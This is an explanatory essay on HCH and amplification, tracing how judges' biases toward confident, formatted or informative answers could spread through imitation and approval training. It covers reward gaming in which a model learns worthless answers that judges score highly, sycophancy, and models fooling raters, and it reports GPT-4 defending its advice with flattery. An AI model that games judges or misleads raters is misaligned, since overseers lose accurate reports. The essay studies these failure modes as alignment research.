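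Judges can still mark an answer down for being short. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small models rate how relevant passages were to a search query. Summarising a passage lowered its rating even when another model had confirmed that the meaning was the same. Expanding passages raised the ratings of those that had scored low and sometimes lowered the ratings of those that had scored high. Hugh's hedged answer is only a couple of sentences long, so judges like these might rate it lower even if they didn't generally prefer long answers.

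### Formatting, fluency and tone

The strongest effects of formatting appear when two answers have the same content. Soumik wrote each answer in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. On a scale from −1 to +1, where positive scores mean a preference for markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. In this small sample, they preferred markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges with the largest biases chose it 73% to 97% of the time. *From Lists to Emojis* also found that models trained to predict human preferences favour lists, links, bold text and emojis.

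These results seem to conflict with those of Yin and colleagues, whose judges resisted formatting in 91% to 98% of cases. The two studies used different models and different tasks. Yin and colleagues' judges could look for an error in school-level maths, which gave them a reason to reject the tidy answer. Soumik's judges had no such reason, because the two answers had the same content. Formatting seems to act largely as a tie-breaker, and two sub-answers may look equally good to a parent who can't check them, even when one is wrong.

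Fluency can also outweigh accuracy. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Hosking and colleagues found that a flaw in one quality can lower people's judgments of another. They sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written to a different question. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these answers, even though being irrelevant doesn't make an answer's facts less accurate.

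Tone affects people and models differently. Among the Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, model judges reacted badly to emotion of any kind. The judges compared pairs of correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. When the clearer answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the typical decision model's accuracy at picking it fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models also showed this bias. The drop is probably not due to tone alone, because rewriting an answer to add emotion may also make it less clear. One angry version, for example, began with a question about whether everything really had to be spelled out.

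### Answers that seem informative

An answer can also appeal to a judge because it gives more information. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare two answers to a question about a picture. In one example, the picture shows a park bench and the question asks for the park's name. The right answer is that the name isn't visible, while the wrong answer gives a name and adds that it is inscribed on the bench. The judge chose the wrong answer, although the same model correctly replied that the picture didn't show the name when asked directly.

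Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the picture, which answer in each pair was more informative. Judges were less accurate when people had preferred the less informative answer than when people had preferred the more informative one, by 59 percentage points for GPT-4o and 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Length explains only part of this difference, since gaps of 45 and 34 points remained after the researchers made the answers equally long. Some of the remaining difference may be because the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer are harder in other ways.

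The judges made little use of the pictures. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 66% of the time with the picture and 65% without it. It scored that well only because it tended to choose the more informative answer, which people usually preferred. In a version of the benchmark where the more informative answer was wrong half the time, the judges' accuracy dropped to around 55%.

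This suggests that a judge who can check an answer may still be swayed by its surface features. These judges had the evidence and could often read it correctly, but still chose the more informative answer. Hugh's one-month answer has the same advantage because it gives him a definite period to use, while the other answer reports a difficulty with clause 2.

### Better judges and bigger juries

More capable judges are usually harder to sway, but every judge in these studies was swayed by at least one cue. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) audited eight models on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which the worse answer often has superficial appeal. The weakest model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, while the MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%. Scores on a measure of how far padding swayed the judge fell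 from 0.55 to about 0.13.

Using a newer model didn't reliably help, however. No MiniMax release was significantly more accurate than the one before it. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest judge in Yin and colleagues' test, chose the wrong answer in about a fifth of the pairs with invented authority.

Shared errors also limit how much a jury of such judges can improve on a single judge. If five judges were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 84% of the time.

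The audit by Yang, Hou and Yang measured how far real votes are from independent with an error correlation, ρ. When ρ is 0, the votes are independent, and when it is 1, all the votes on a question are right or wrong together. The model behind it assumes that some questions are easy for the judge and others hard, so that the chance q of a correct vote varies from question to question. If p is the judge's overall accuracy, q follows a beta distribution with parameters

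α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1).

A high ρ pushes q towards 0 or 1, so the judge gets a given question either nearly always wrong or nearly always right. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, a majority of five votes is right about 71% of the time, roughly one percentage point more than a single vote.

The researchers built each jury by sampling one model several times, with enough randomness for the votes to differ. On LLMBar, the correlation between votes, ρ, was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. A single Qwen3-1.7B judge was right 46.3% of the time, a jury of three 47.5% and a jury of five 48.2%. Because the single judge was right less than half the time, a majority of five independent votes would have been right only about 43% of the time. The correlations are therefore better evidence than the small gain. Predictions that assumed independence were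 typically off by about 8 percentage points on LLMBar, while those that used ρ were off by less than 1.

Mixing models didn't restore independence, and those juries also did worse than independent votes would have. Similarly, Lukassen and colleagues found that presentation cues changed a decision model's verdicts on largely the same prompts as a language model's, with a correlation of 0.95. For copies of Hugh who get the same question about the same answer, ρ would be close to 1.

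### From a single judge to a parent

These experiments tested one reader or model at a time, or a jury voting on the same answers, and none placed the judge in an HCH tree.

The results most relevant to a parent concern judges who are unsure. Lukassen and colleagues recorded how confident their decision models were before adding a cue. In all but two of the tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and a citation on the better answer, which changed even confident verdicts. Hugh's verdict on clause 14 is as evenly balanced as a verdict can be, so tests in which the judge can spot the error probably understate how much presentation would affect him.

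A parent may not notice when it is in this position. The small models that Yu and colleagues tested were almost as confident when wrong as when right. In about three quarters of the pairs where swapping the passages changed a model's choice, the model was over 95% confident both times. The decision models' probabilities were a better sign of error, so some judges may not have this weakness.

Other differences make the results less alarming for a tree of honest copies. Yin and colleagues deliberately added confidence and formatting to wrong answers, reversing the usual link between these features and correctness. Their figures show how somebody could mislead a judge, but not how often a judge would err on answers nobody had tampered with. With honest copies, relying on tone still helps Hugh on average, unless something weakens the link between confidence and correctness. Training models to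 please such a judge can weaken it.

The form of the task matters too. Most of the model judges compared two answers side by side, but a parent who asks a sub-question usually gets one answer and has to decide whether to use it. The experiments with human readers are closer to the parent's situation, since participants accepted or doubted one answer at a time. In those experiments, explanations increased trust in wrong answers as well as right ones, though not always equally.

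A parent can also ask follow-up questions, which most of these tests didn't allow. How well this works depends on who is answering. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. When they questioned its advice, it tended to defend its original recommendation with more statistics, then apologies and flattery, then a wider mix of arguments. GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers observed these conversations without a comparison group. An honest copy of Hugh would have no reason to behave like this, and if Hugh asked it about clause 14 again, it could quote the definition in clause 2.

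## Does the idealised tree reward answers that merely look good?

Suppose Hugh prefers the tidy one-month answer and tells the tenant they can leave on 10 March. The copy who wrote that answer has already finished and never learns what Hugh thought of it. If somebody asks about clause 14 again tomorrow, the simulation starts from the same Hugh, who writes what he would have written anyway.

According to the basic argument, HCH doesn't reward answers for looking good. A child's answer depends on the question, what the person is like and the sub-answers from below. The parent's opinion of that answer affects what the parent writes next, so it can influence answers higher up the tree, but it doesn't change how children answer.

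The same point follows from the definition of HCH. Imagine a table T that lists the machine's answer to every possible question. Put Hugh in a room with one question, let him look up anything he likes in T, and record what he writes. Repeating this for every question produces a new table, F(T). HCH is a table that this procedure leaves unchanged:

T = F(T).

F includes all of Hugh's habits, so his weakness for bold type affects how he uses the entries he looks up. Max-HCH, unlike F, includes a score for how much a reader likes an entry, so there the same weakness shapes the answers themselves.

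Honest mistakes can still mislead Hugh. A copy who misreads clause 2 may confidently write "one month". In the earlier calculation, the more confident of two conflicting answers was right about nine times in ten. That figure depends on how Hugh writes. In the ideal tree it stays the same however heavily he relies on a confident tone, even after a million leases, because nothing in the tree selects for wording that would fool him.

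Christiano gave a more general version of the argument in reply to the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that a collection of well-behaved agents would behave well as a whole. Christiano said his case didn't depend on the assumption that it would. He thought specific optimisation pressures caused misalignment, so he wanted to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. When a reader took this to mean that he had already removed the pressures, Christiano answered that removing them was the goal, and the reason one might hope for a good result.

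### A known optimum

Hubinger turned the argument into a claim about training. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the training target. Hubinger called a loss "outer aligned at optimum" if every model with the lowest possible loss is trying to do what its designers want.

In imitation training, a model with the lowest possible loss gives exactly the answers of the HCH tree. Researchers can therefore ask whether the optimum is trustworthy by reasoning about a large group of people who consult each other, without training a model. Hubinger hoped that all the optimisation would come from the people in the tree, because it contains only people and the designers can control what they do. In particular, he wanted none of it to come from "memetic selection", in which ideas win because they are good at spreading.

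No real training run reaches the lowest possible loss, but Hubinger thought the optimum still mattered as training becomes more powerful. He argued that if designers know the loss is still linked to their goal at the optimum, they can almost entirely rule out extremal and causal Goodhart failures. Regressional and adversarial failures would also vanish in the limit, but could appear before then. For example, a model might learn a goal that merely correlates with the intended one, or behave well only to get through training.

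The claim about extremal failures seems somewhat hasty, since a link that holds at the optimum could still break short of it. More importantly for parents, Hubinger's argument concerns the training loss, not the proxies people use inside the tree. A perfect imitation of HCH also reproduces Hugh's weakness for bold type. Hubinger accepted such errors, saying that HCH would still have "benign failures" and that he was defending only the claim that it tries to do what people want. Wrongly telling the tenant to leave on 10 March would be a benign failure in this sense.

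The argument also requires a model that chooses its answers only by how well they match the tree. Hubinger calls such a model myopic because it ignores the consequences of its output. A model that considered them might give simpler, less useful answers to make the person reading them easier to predict. The parent's reaction would then influence the child's answer even though the training used pure imitation.

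### Answers that support themselves

Hubinger's argument assumes that there is a single tree to imitate, but the equation T = F(T) may have several solutions or none. Suppose the question is "What does the machine answer to this question?" and Hugh looks it up in the table T and copies the entry. Then a table containing "yes" and a table containing "no" both solve the equation. If he always writes the opposite of the entry, no table solves it, and applying F repeatedly makes the entry flip back and forth forever.

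The commenter cousin_it worried about solutions of the first kind. He suggested a universal answer that brainwashes its readers into repeating it, and a machine that is irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. He asked whether an approximation of HCH would find the right solution. The universal answer would be an extreme case of an answer that succeeds by its effect on the reader. It would stay in the table because everyone who looks it up writes it down again, even if it has nothing to do with the question.

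paulfchristiano replied that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out. One way is to make sure that every line of questioning ends. Hugh answers some questions without looking anything up, so those entries are the same in every solution. Entries that depend only on those must then be the same too, and so on up to the question at the top. Richard_Kennaway, another commenter, proposed a rule that would guarantee this, under which Hugh may ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than the one he is answering, in some well-ordered sense.

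Rafael Harth described a version of HCH built from the bottom up. The first system predicts what the person would say without help, the second predicts their answer with access to the first, and each later system builds on the one before. The amplify-and-distill loop also builds from the bottom up, but this doesn't rule out a bad solution when data and training are limited.

If every branch of the tree ends, someone in the tree has to write a universal answer before anyone can copy it, because the people at the bottom have no sub-answers to copy from.

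### Messages that are good at travelling

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, imagined a person far down the tree who ignores their question and sends up an urgent message for whoever asked the original one, with an argument attached. In a tree of a billion people, one of them may well do this. If the argument is compelling, the parent may pass it on, and so may the parent's parent. In a very large tree, many such messages would appear and compete for a place in the next answer up. Wentworth thought the messages that won could be extremely persuasive, whether or not they were true, even if everyone in the tree was doing their best.

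Small differences in persuasiveness compound over many levels. A message from the bottom of cousin_it's ten-level tree has to get past nine readers. If each reader has a 90% chance of passing it on, it reaches the top about 39% of the time, compared with about 0.2% if each has a 50% chance.

The messages that travel furthest would probably be ways of framing the problem, moods or confident tones, rather than anything that looks like brainwashing. Each person reads a sub-answer and then writes a new one in their own words, so a message that depends on its exact wording is unlikely to last. Tone is more robust because people often pick up the manner of what they read. Alignment researchers call a pattern like this an attractor, meaning that answers which stray from it a little tend to drift back. Nobody has tested how strongly an HCH tree would pull answers towards a particular style, but this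 is a plausible way for surface features to spread without any training, or even a parent choosing between answers. If the copy working on clause 14 leaves out a doubt about the definition in clause 2, Hugh can't put it back.

Wentworth's case drew heavily on problems in human institutions, and Wei Dai questioned whether those problems would carry over to HCH. He had studied economic theories of why firms exist and where markets become inefficient, and said that they all depend on people having different interests. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies disappear from the models. Unlike real people, the people in an HCH tree all want the same thing and work for free, so Wei Dai asked why that wouldn't be enough to avoid the problems. He was still fairly sceptical about HCH for other reasons.

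Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where hardly anyone tried to grab credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He also thought that people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers unintentionally. Every copy of Hugh might do this. An answer that omits the counter-evidence would look stronger to the parent and be more likely to move further up the tree.

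Shared aims remove one source of misleading answers, since no copy of Hugh wants to deceive another. But parents can still find some honest answers more convincing than others, which is all Wentworth's mechanism requires. Its importance depends on how often people write misleading messages and how often parents believe them, neither of which Wentworth estimated. A correct answer can also spread because it is convincing, particularly when parents can check it.

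Another commenter suggested putting the people in a science laboratory so they could test many of the sub-answers by experiment. He thought HCH was especially vulnerable to persuasive messages because its members can so rarely check their ideas against the world. Wentworth agreed that experiments would make him much more optimistic. They would help most with questions such as whether a metal cracks when it gets cold. There is no obvious experiment to test what clause 14 means, but somebody could still check an answer by reading the lease.

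Wentworth also considered a tree made of copies of himself. He guessed that persuasive messages wouldn't cripple it, because his copies would be watching for them, but he was less hopeful about trees made of copies of most other people. He didn't entirely trust this guess, because he thought that most people probably expect a bureaucracy of themselves to work better than existing ones, and that most of them are probably wrong.

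The same commenter argued that an HCH tree could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking and criticism, with many teams trying different approaches. Wentworth didn't think this solved the problem. If he can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake, he probably can't tell who can, so delegating the judgement doesn't help. The commenter thought a carefully chosen team might do well enough, and the two did not resolve their disagreement.

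### When the person runs a search

So far the persuasive answers have arisen by accident, but Hugh could also search for them without realising it. He might list every answer he can think of about clause 14, ask a copy of himself to rate each one, and return the answer with the highest rating. This method is sensible if the ratings are good, but if the copy likes bold type, Hugh has searched for the answer that best exploits a weakness they share.

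William Saunders (posting as William_S, 2019) pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that imitation doesn't rule out such a search. For a question Y and an amplified model M2, he defined X* as the answer that M2 would rate highest if asked "How good is answer X to Y?" Approval training looks for X*, but a person free to use any method can look for it too, by asking M2 to rate every possible answer. A model that imitates this person perfectly will carry out the same search.

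A tree could search through a huge number of answers without any training. The bottom level of cousin_it's tree has a billion people. If each of them wrote one candidate answer, and every parent passed on the best of the ten it received, the top answer would be selected from a billion candidates. However, the copies would need different starting points or instructions for their answers to differ.

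Wei Dai objected that a person who worries about safety might search only a few candidates. Imitation should then reproduce that limited search, and there is no reason to expect it to find X*. William_S answered that he meant a version in which the person is free to do anything. Designers could instruct the person to limit the search, but he thought it might then be hard to keep the system capable. They would also need to work out what kind of limited search is safe.

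In a separate exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai argued that a search by a person is likely to be safer than one by a training process. The person knows the question, and can decide how many candidates to consider and how to avoid producing one that exploits a flaw in the ratings. For instance, Hugh could stop after five readings of clause 14 and discard any that didn't quote the lease. A training process can't make such judgements, so its designers have to choose the safeguards in advance and apply them to every question.

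This is a real difference, but it depends on Hugh knowing his weaknesses. He can't avoid tidy wrong answers if he thinks tidiness is a sign of care. Christiano also saw a limit to avoiding search. He said that searching many actions for the one with the highest rating works so well that a competitive system has to be able to do it. He concluded that the designers would have to fix the judge's flaws anyway.

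Hubinger responded to such worries by proposing to give the people in the tree instructions. He thought that if the designers can tell them not to run arbitrary computer programs, there is a strong case that the whole tree will be aligned. A reader replied that human society is also a group of humans, and often does things that no intelligent individual would decide to do. Saunders thought Hubinger still had to supply the details. He said imitation training isn't clearly different from approval training until the instructions also rule out searching for the text that gets the most approval. Writing such instructions for a highly capable system could take a lot of further alignment work.

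Wei Dai pointed out that instructions can make a tree trivially safe. If the people in it may answer only simple arithmetic questions, the tree is harmless but nearly useless. Claiming that HCH is aligned therefore means little without also specifying what the tree can do. Hubinger called this a good point and said he actually thought a tree of carefully instructed people was more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned.

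The disagreement is partly about how many problems people can solve without a large search. Saunders agreed that imitation is more likely to be safe by default where splitting a question is enough, and he wanted to use imitation as much as possible. But he suspected that many problems would need a search for highly rated answers. His example was finding better ways to split questions than people already use. For these problems, the people in the tree would have to rely on the same judgements that cause trouble in approval training.

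The idealised tree has no training pressure, but it has selection pressure wherever a parent chooses among candidate answers. If Hugh asks one copy about clause 14 of the lease and uses the reply, his taste in formatting doesn't influence which answer he gets, although it may affect how much he trusts it. If he gives two copies different instructions and keeps the answer he likes better, bold type can decide which one he keeps. This pressure doesn't carry over to the next question, which starts with the same Hugh.

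## How does training turn a parent's judgement into a target?

Training lets a parent's judgement of one answer influence later ones. If Hugh rates a model's answers about leases and gives the tidy one-month answer a high mark, training on that mark changes the model that answers the next question. His taste in formatting can then affect how later sub-answers read, depending on what the distillation step rewards.

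### Two updates

Saunders, posting as William_S, wrote the two kinds of distillation as rules for adjusting a model after each question. M1 is the current model, and M2 is an amplified version of M1, such as Hugh consulting many copies of it. Y is a question, X is a possible answer, and p(X) is the probability that the model in training answers Y with X.

In the plainest form of imitation training, M2 answers the question and the model learns to copy it. If A is M2's answer, training moves the model a small step in the direction

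∇ log p(A).

The symbol ∇ stands for the change to the model's internal numbers that most quickly raises the quantity written after it, so each step makes A more likely. The rule doesn't include Hugh's opinion of A.

In approval training, the model answers first. It draws an answer X according to its current probabilities, M2 rates X, and training moves the model in the direction

M2("How good is answer X to Y?") × ∇ log p(X).

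A high rating produces a large step towards X, and a low rating produces a small one. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, over many samples the answers with above-average ratings become more likely and the rest become less likely.

Suppose the model has only two possible answers about clause 14, and a single internal number sets the odds between them. If Hugh, with help, writes the hedged two-month answer 80% of the time and the tidy one-month answer 20% of the time, imitation training settles at the same 80% and 20%. In approval training, the average push towards the tidy answer is

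p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂),

where p is the current probability of the tidy answer, r₁ is its average rating and r₂ is the average rating of the hedged one. If the ratings are 0.55 and 0.50, the push is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the tidy answer ends up with nearly all the probability. Imitation copies how often Hugh writes each answer, while approval training turns a slight preference into a near-certainty.

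The rating also covers the whole answer. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pictured the model adding one word at a time and receiving no reward until the answer is complete. A single high rating therefore gives as much credit to the bold type as to the words "one month". Training can separate the two only by comparing many answers. Any answer can use bold type, but "one month" fits very few questions, so a model may well learn to use bold type before it learns anything about leases.

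### Do both updates lead to the same answer?

Saunders claimed that with perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both kinds of training converge on X*, the answer M2 would rate highest. For imitation, his claim relied on a different update from the one above. This update samples alternatives to the model's current answer, then trains the model to copy whichever answer, current or sampled, M2 rates highest.

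Shah agreed with Wei Dai that this didn't sound like imitation, and said both of Saunders's updates sounded like reinforcement learning. The "imitation" update combined a random search with gradient steps, and replacing M2's rating with any other reward would give an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. For true imitation, Shah suggested training the model on M2's answers to many questions.

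The objection seems right about the update Saunders wrote down. In Shah's version, the model ends up matching M2's own answers. It reaches X* only if M2 already searches for X*, as a person free to use any method might.

The labels overlap, though. Christiano said that by "imitation learning" he normally meant methods that infer a reward from demonstrations and then train on it, so an algorithm can use reinforcement learning and still imitate. When a parent favours answers with bold type, it matters most whether the reward measures how close an answer is to what Hugh would write or how much Hugh likes reading it.

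Saunders expected the best systems to combine imitation with learning to maximise a score. In his example, a model plays a video game, and an amplified system rates its moves after asking for the most useful information about what each move would do. The system could learn to rate moves by imitation, while the model that supplies the information learns to maximise a score for usefulness. A tree like this would contain some children trained to get high scores from their parents, even though the parents learned by imitation.

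### A toy parent

A simple model shows how a surface feature affects the reward. Suppose Hugh accepts an answer with probability

P = σ(q + b·s), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 50%. Detected quality, q, is positive if Hugh sees signs that the answer is right, negative if he sees signs that it is wrong, and zero if he can't tell. The surface feature, s, is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hedged one, and the weight b measures how much the answer's confidence sways him. For illustration, the table uses b = 0.2, a mild bias toward confident answers, and sets q to +1 or −1 when Hugh has read the definition in clause 2.

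| Answer about clause 14 | Accepted if Hugh can't check | Accepted if he has read the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Two months, hedged (right) | 50% | 73% |
| Two months, confident (right) | 55% | 77% |
| One month, hedged (wrong) | 50% | 27% |
| One month, confident (wrong) | 55% | 31% |

In both columns, the confident version of an answer beats the hedged version. This holds for any positive b, because P then increases with s, at a rate of b × P × (1 − P). Letting Hugh read the definition leaves the push towards confidence in place but adds a much stronger push towards the right notice period.

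If he can't check, he rates the two confident answers equally. Training on his approval then won't favour "two months", and other factors decide which answer spreads. The wrong answer has an advantage here, because someone who has overlooked the definition in clause 2 has no doubts to report. If attempts at the right answer usually mention the definition, they will usually lose to the wrong one.

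Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. They studied training that maximises a reward r while staying close to the original model, with a number β for how strongly it pursues the reward. For any measurable property g of an answer, the average amount of g changes by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance among the original model's answers and Z is the average of e^(βr). The property becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in answers with a high e^(βr).

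The copies in the earlier lease calculation sounded confident in 65% of their answers. If a model starts at that rate and Hugh can't check, its optimal share of confident answers is 75% at β = 10 and over 99% at β = 100.

Weak training doesn't always predict the effect of strong training. As β grows, a few answers with extremely high rewards count for more, and Shapira and colleagues show that these answers can reverse the direction of the change. So if confidence falls in a short trial, it may not keep falling as training continues.

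They studied sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this bias changed the models' behaviour in every setup. A parent can invite the same problem by asking a leading question such as "Clause 14 only requires one month, doesn't it?"

A model can become more accurate as it learns to sound more confident. Hugh's copies were right 70% of the time overall, but 86% of the time when they sounded confident. Suppose a model's possible answers to each question have the same mix of confident and hedged, right and wrong. If training only moves probability from the hedged answers to the confident ones it could already have given, its accuracy will rise towards 86%, and Hugh will be right to trust it.

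Alternatively, the model could learn to word the same answers more confidently. Its accuracy would then stay at 70% while Hugh continued to expect 86%. If he can't check, he rewards both changes equally.

The formula describes the first change, because the ideal solution reweights the answers to each question separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so it can learn a tone and apply it everywhere. That is probably easier than learning which of its lease answers deserve confidence.

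### The search is in the training

Commenting on Saunders's post, Wei Dai described how this could happen by chance, even if the model has no aim of deceiving Hugh. Suppose a flaw in the judge leads it to give some bad answer an unusually high rating. If training continues for long enough, the model will eventually produce that answer through random sampling. The update makes the answer more likely, so the model produces it more often, and each high rating makes it more likely still. Saunders agreed, and thought both of his updates had this problem.

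This matters for a defence Christiano had hoped would work, in which a judge who is smarter than the model and can see some of its thinking notices when it is planning an attack. Wei Dai replied that the model may have no such plan. It could be thinking about something else in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the judge, and training would keep that thinking because it scored well. In the lease example, a model that has learned to leave out doubts needn't think about Hugh at all, so Hugh could read all its thoughts and find no intention to mislead him.

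Hubinger gave two reasons to be less worried. He expected the training process to be much less clever than the model, so the most dangerous attacks would come from the model. He also expected training to change models slowly and continuously, so an amplified earlier version could inspect each stage and catch a problem as it developed.

Wei Dai answered that even a simple process can find every flaw given enough computing power, and that future training methods might be neither simple nor gradual. Hubinger admitted that how to look for such attacks was still a very open question.

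Wei Dai also suspected that reward gaming had been rare only because training had used so little computation. More recent results support him. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on the scores of a model judge. After about 700 to 1,000 rounds, when the judge had scored at least 700,000 answers, the model's scores began to climb much faster. It had found a pattern of worthless answers that both this judge and much stronger ones scored highly.

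The model probably got past the stronger judges because training tried huge numbers of answers and reinforced the successful ones. It seems too small to have done so by reasoning about the judges.

### Parents who depend on trained children

In the toy model, Hugh judged better after reading the definition in clause 2. A parent in approval training may instead ask a model for the definition, and that model has also been trained to win a parent's approval. This happens in the mixed tree of people and models that Hubinger described, where the models lower down are older.

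Suppose an older model confidently gives Hugh a wrong definition that makes the notice period one month. Hugh then sees signs that the correct two-month answer is wrong, and the pattern in the second column of the table reverses. He accepts the wrong one-month answer 77% of the time when it is stated confidently, and the correct answer only 31% of the time when it is stated just as confidently. He is worse off than when he couldn't check at all, and the newest model learns from his ratings.

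Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee anything about the mixed tree, especially because the models could game the ratings. He also noted that approval training directly rewards a model for fooling the person who rates it, which might make the model more deceptive or harder to inspect from the inside. However, training a model to be more helpful could also strengthen the amplified judge, which would make the judge harder to fool.

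Some bad ideas sound convincing but fail as soon as somebody tries them, so designers would quickly notice a model producing them. Hubinger was more worried about ideas that take a long time to fail, because approval training could look much better than it was in the meantime. The wrong answer about clause 14 might cause no trouble until the tenant tried to leave in March, and by then the model could have gone through thousands more rounds of training.

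### Approval or a correct final answer

Designers could also reward every child according to whether the answer at the top of the tree is right. Suppose Hugh has no other source on clause 14 and can't check the answers he gets. In the toy model, the hedged two-month answer leads him to the right notice period 50% of the time, the confident one 55% of the time, and the one-month answers never do. This scheme still favours confidence, because Hugh has to believe a right answer to use it, but it never rewards confidence in a wrong answer about the notice period.

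When the reward depends on the answer to the tenant's original question, it reflects the quality of each child's answer less reliably. A child who answers "three months" is wrong about clause 14, but Hugh would still conclude, correctly, that the tenant can't leave in March, and the child would get full credit. A child who correctly answers "two months" could lose credit because of a mistake in another branch. In cousin_it's ten-level tree, a single verdict at the top would determine the reward for more than a billion answers.

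Ought preferred to supervise the steps of reasoning. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives two reasons for this. Many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, have no outcome to train on, and a powerful system may learn to game whatever measures the outcome. Approval training needs no outcome because a parent judges the work itself, so it depends on the parent judging well.

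A reward for correct answers also depends on the judge that checks them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the judge compared each answer with a reference solution but still rewarded empty openings, such as the single word "Solution", and the model learned to write little else.

### Imitation with a filter

Imitation training keeps Hugh's taste out of the reward only as long as nobody uses it to choose the examples. Suppose the model drafts answers about leases, Hugh accepts or rejects each one, and the model learns to copy those he accepts. Every step is then an imitation step, ∇ log p(X). But a draft leads to a step only if Hugh accepts it, so the average step for each draft is

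(chance that Hugh accepts X) × ∇ log p(X).

This is the approval update, with the chance of acceptance as the rating.

Filtering of this kind is very common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it "rejection sampling". A model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the original model trains on the best ones with the same loss used in ordinary instruction training. WebGPT and the Llama 2 chat models used it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) interprets training on only the positively rewarded samples as a form of reward-weighted training.

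Even a weak filter has a large effect if the process repeats. Suppose 65% of the model's answers are confident at first, and Hugh, who can't check them, accepts 55% of the confident ones and 50% of the hedged ones. If the model copies the accepted answers exactly, each round multiplies the odds of a confident answer by about 1.1, so 83% of its answers are confident after ten rounds and over 99% after fifty.

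Best-of-n selection applies stronger pressure. If Hugh always prefers confident drafts and picks his favorite of four, more than 98% of his picks in the first round are confident. Shapira and colleagues proved that this kind of selection also amplifies whatever is over-represented among the top-rated answers.

Filtering would spread correct answers just as quickly if somebody checked the drafts against the lease before accepting them. So nobody can tell whether a parent's tastes are shaping the model until the designers of an imitation scheme say how they choose their examples.

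### Why researchers moved to approval anyway

Given these problems, Wei Dai wondered why Christiano and Ought preferred reinforcement learning. As he understood it, people normally used reinforcement learning when nobody could demonstrate the task, when rating an answer was easier than writing one, or when they wanted the model to surpass its demonstrators. None of these reasons seemed to apply, because the amplified system could demonstrate the task at exactly the level the model was meant to reach. He later found an older post by Christiano that answered much of his question.

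In the Arbital post *Against mimicry*, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. The person takes about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5% of attempts, the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

The person wants the robot to stack successfully, even if it does so slowly. But by many natural standards, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because it then matches the person in 5% of attempts, whereas a robot that stacks slowly never does anything the person does.

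Something similar could happen with the lease. Suppose Hugh and his helpers usually reach "two months" through a short argument about clause 2, but occasionally write "I couldn't work this out". A model might not be able to reproduce that argument, but could still reach the right answer by a longer route that Hugh never takes. Under a strict measure of imitation, the model would score best by always giving up.

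Readers of the post asked whether a better measure of distance would solve this. One suggested a measure that gives credit for near misses, so that slow stacking counts as close to fast stacking. This might work for blocks but is much harder for text. The sentences "clause 14 requires one month" and "clause 14 requires two months" are worded almost identically, and two correct explanations may share hardly any words.

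Christiano suggested falling back on maximisation, for example by having someone rate how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. But this brings back a judge, who may go by surface features. Hubinger noted that approval training could in principle recover HCH if the person rated each answer by how far it was from what they would have written before seeing it. He doubted this would prevent gaming, because the person would still read the model's answer, which could change how they thought about the rating.

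Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a compromise in which the student model writes its own answers and a strong teacher model grades every token (a word or piece of a word). The student therefore gets feedback on the situations it actually reaches. If the grade reflects how likely the teacher would be to write the same token, the student is still imitating the teacher, and the difficulty with the blocks remains, because a teacher who always stacks quickly would give slow stacking a very low grade.

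Christiano was mainly thinking of models that imitate an amplified system. As the loop continues, that system keeps improving, and its answers may eventually be too good for the model to copy. Wei Dai suggested that the amplified system could simplify its answers to suit the model, as a teacher does for a child. It could raise the difficulty gradually and lower it whenever the model stopped learning. This might help, but someone would have to work out how to do it.

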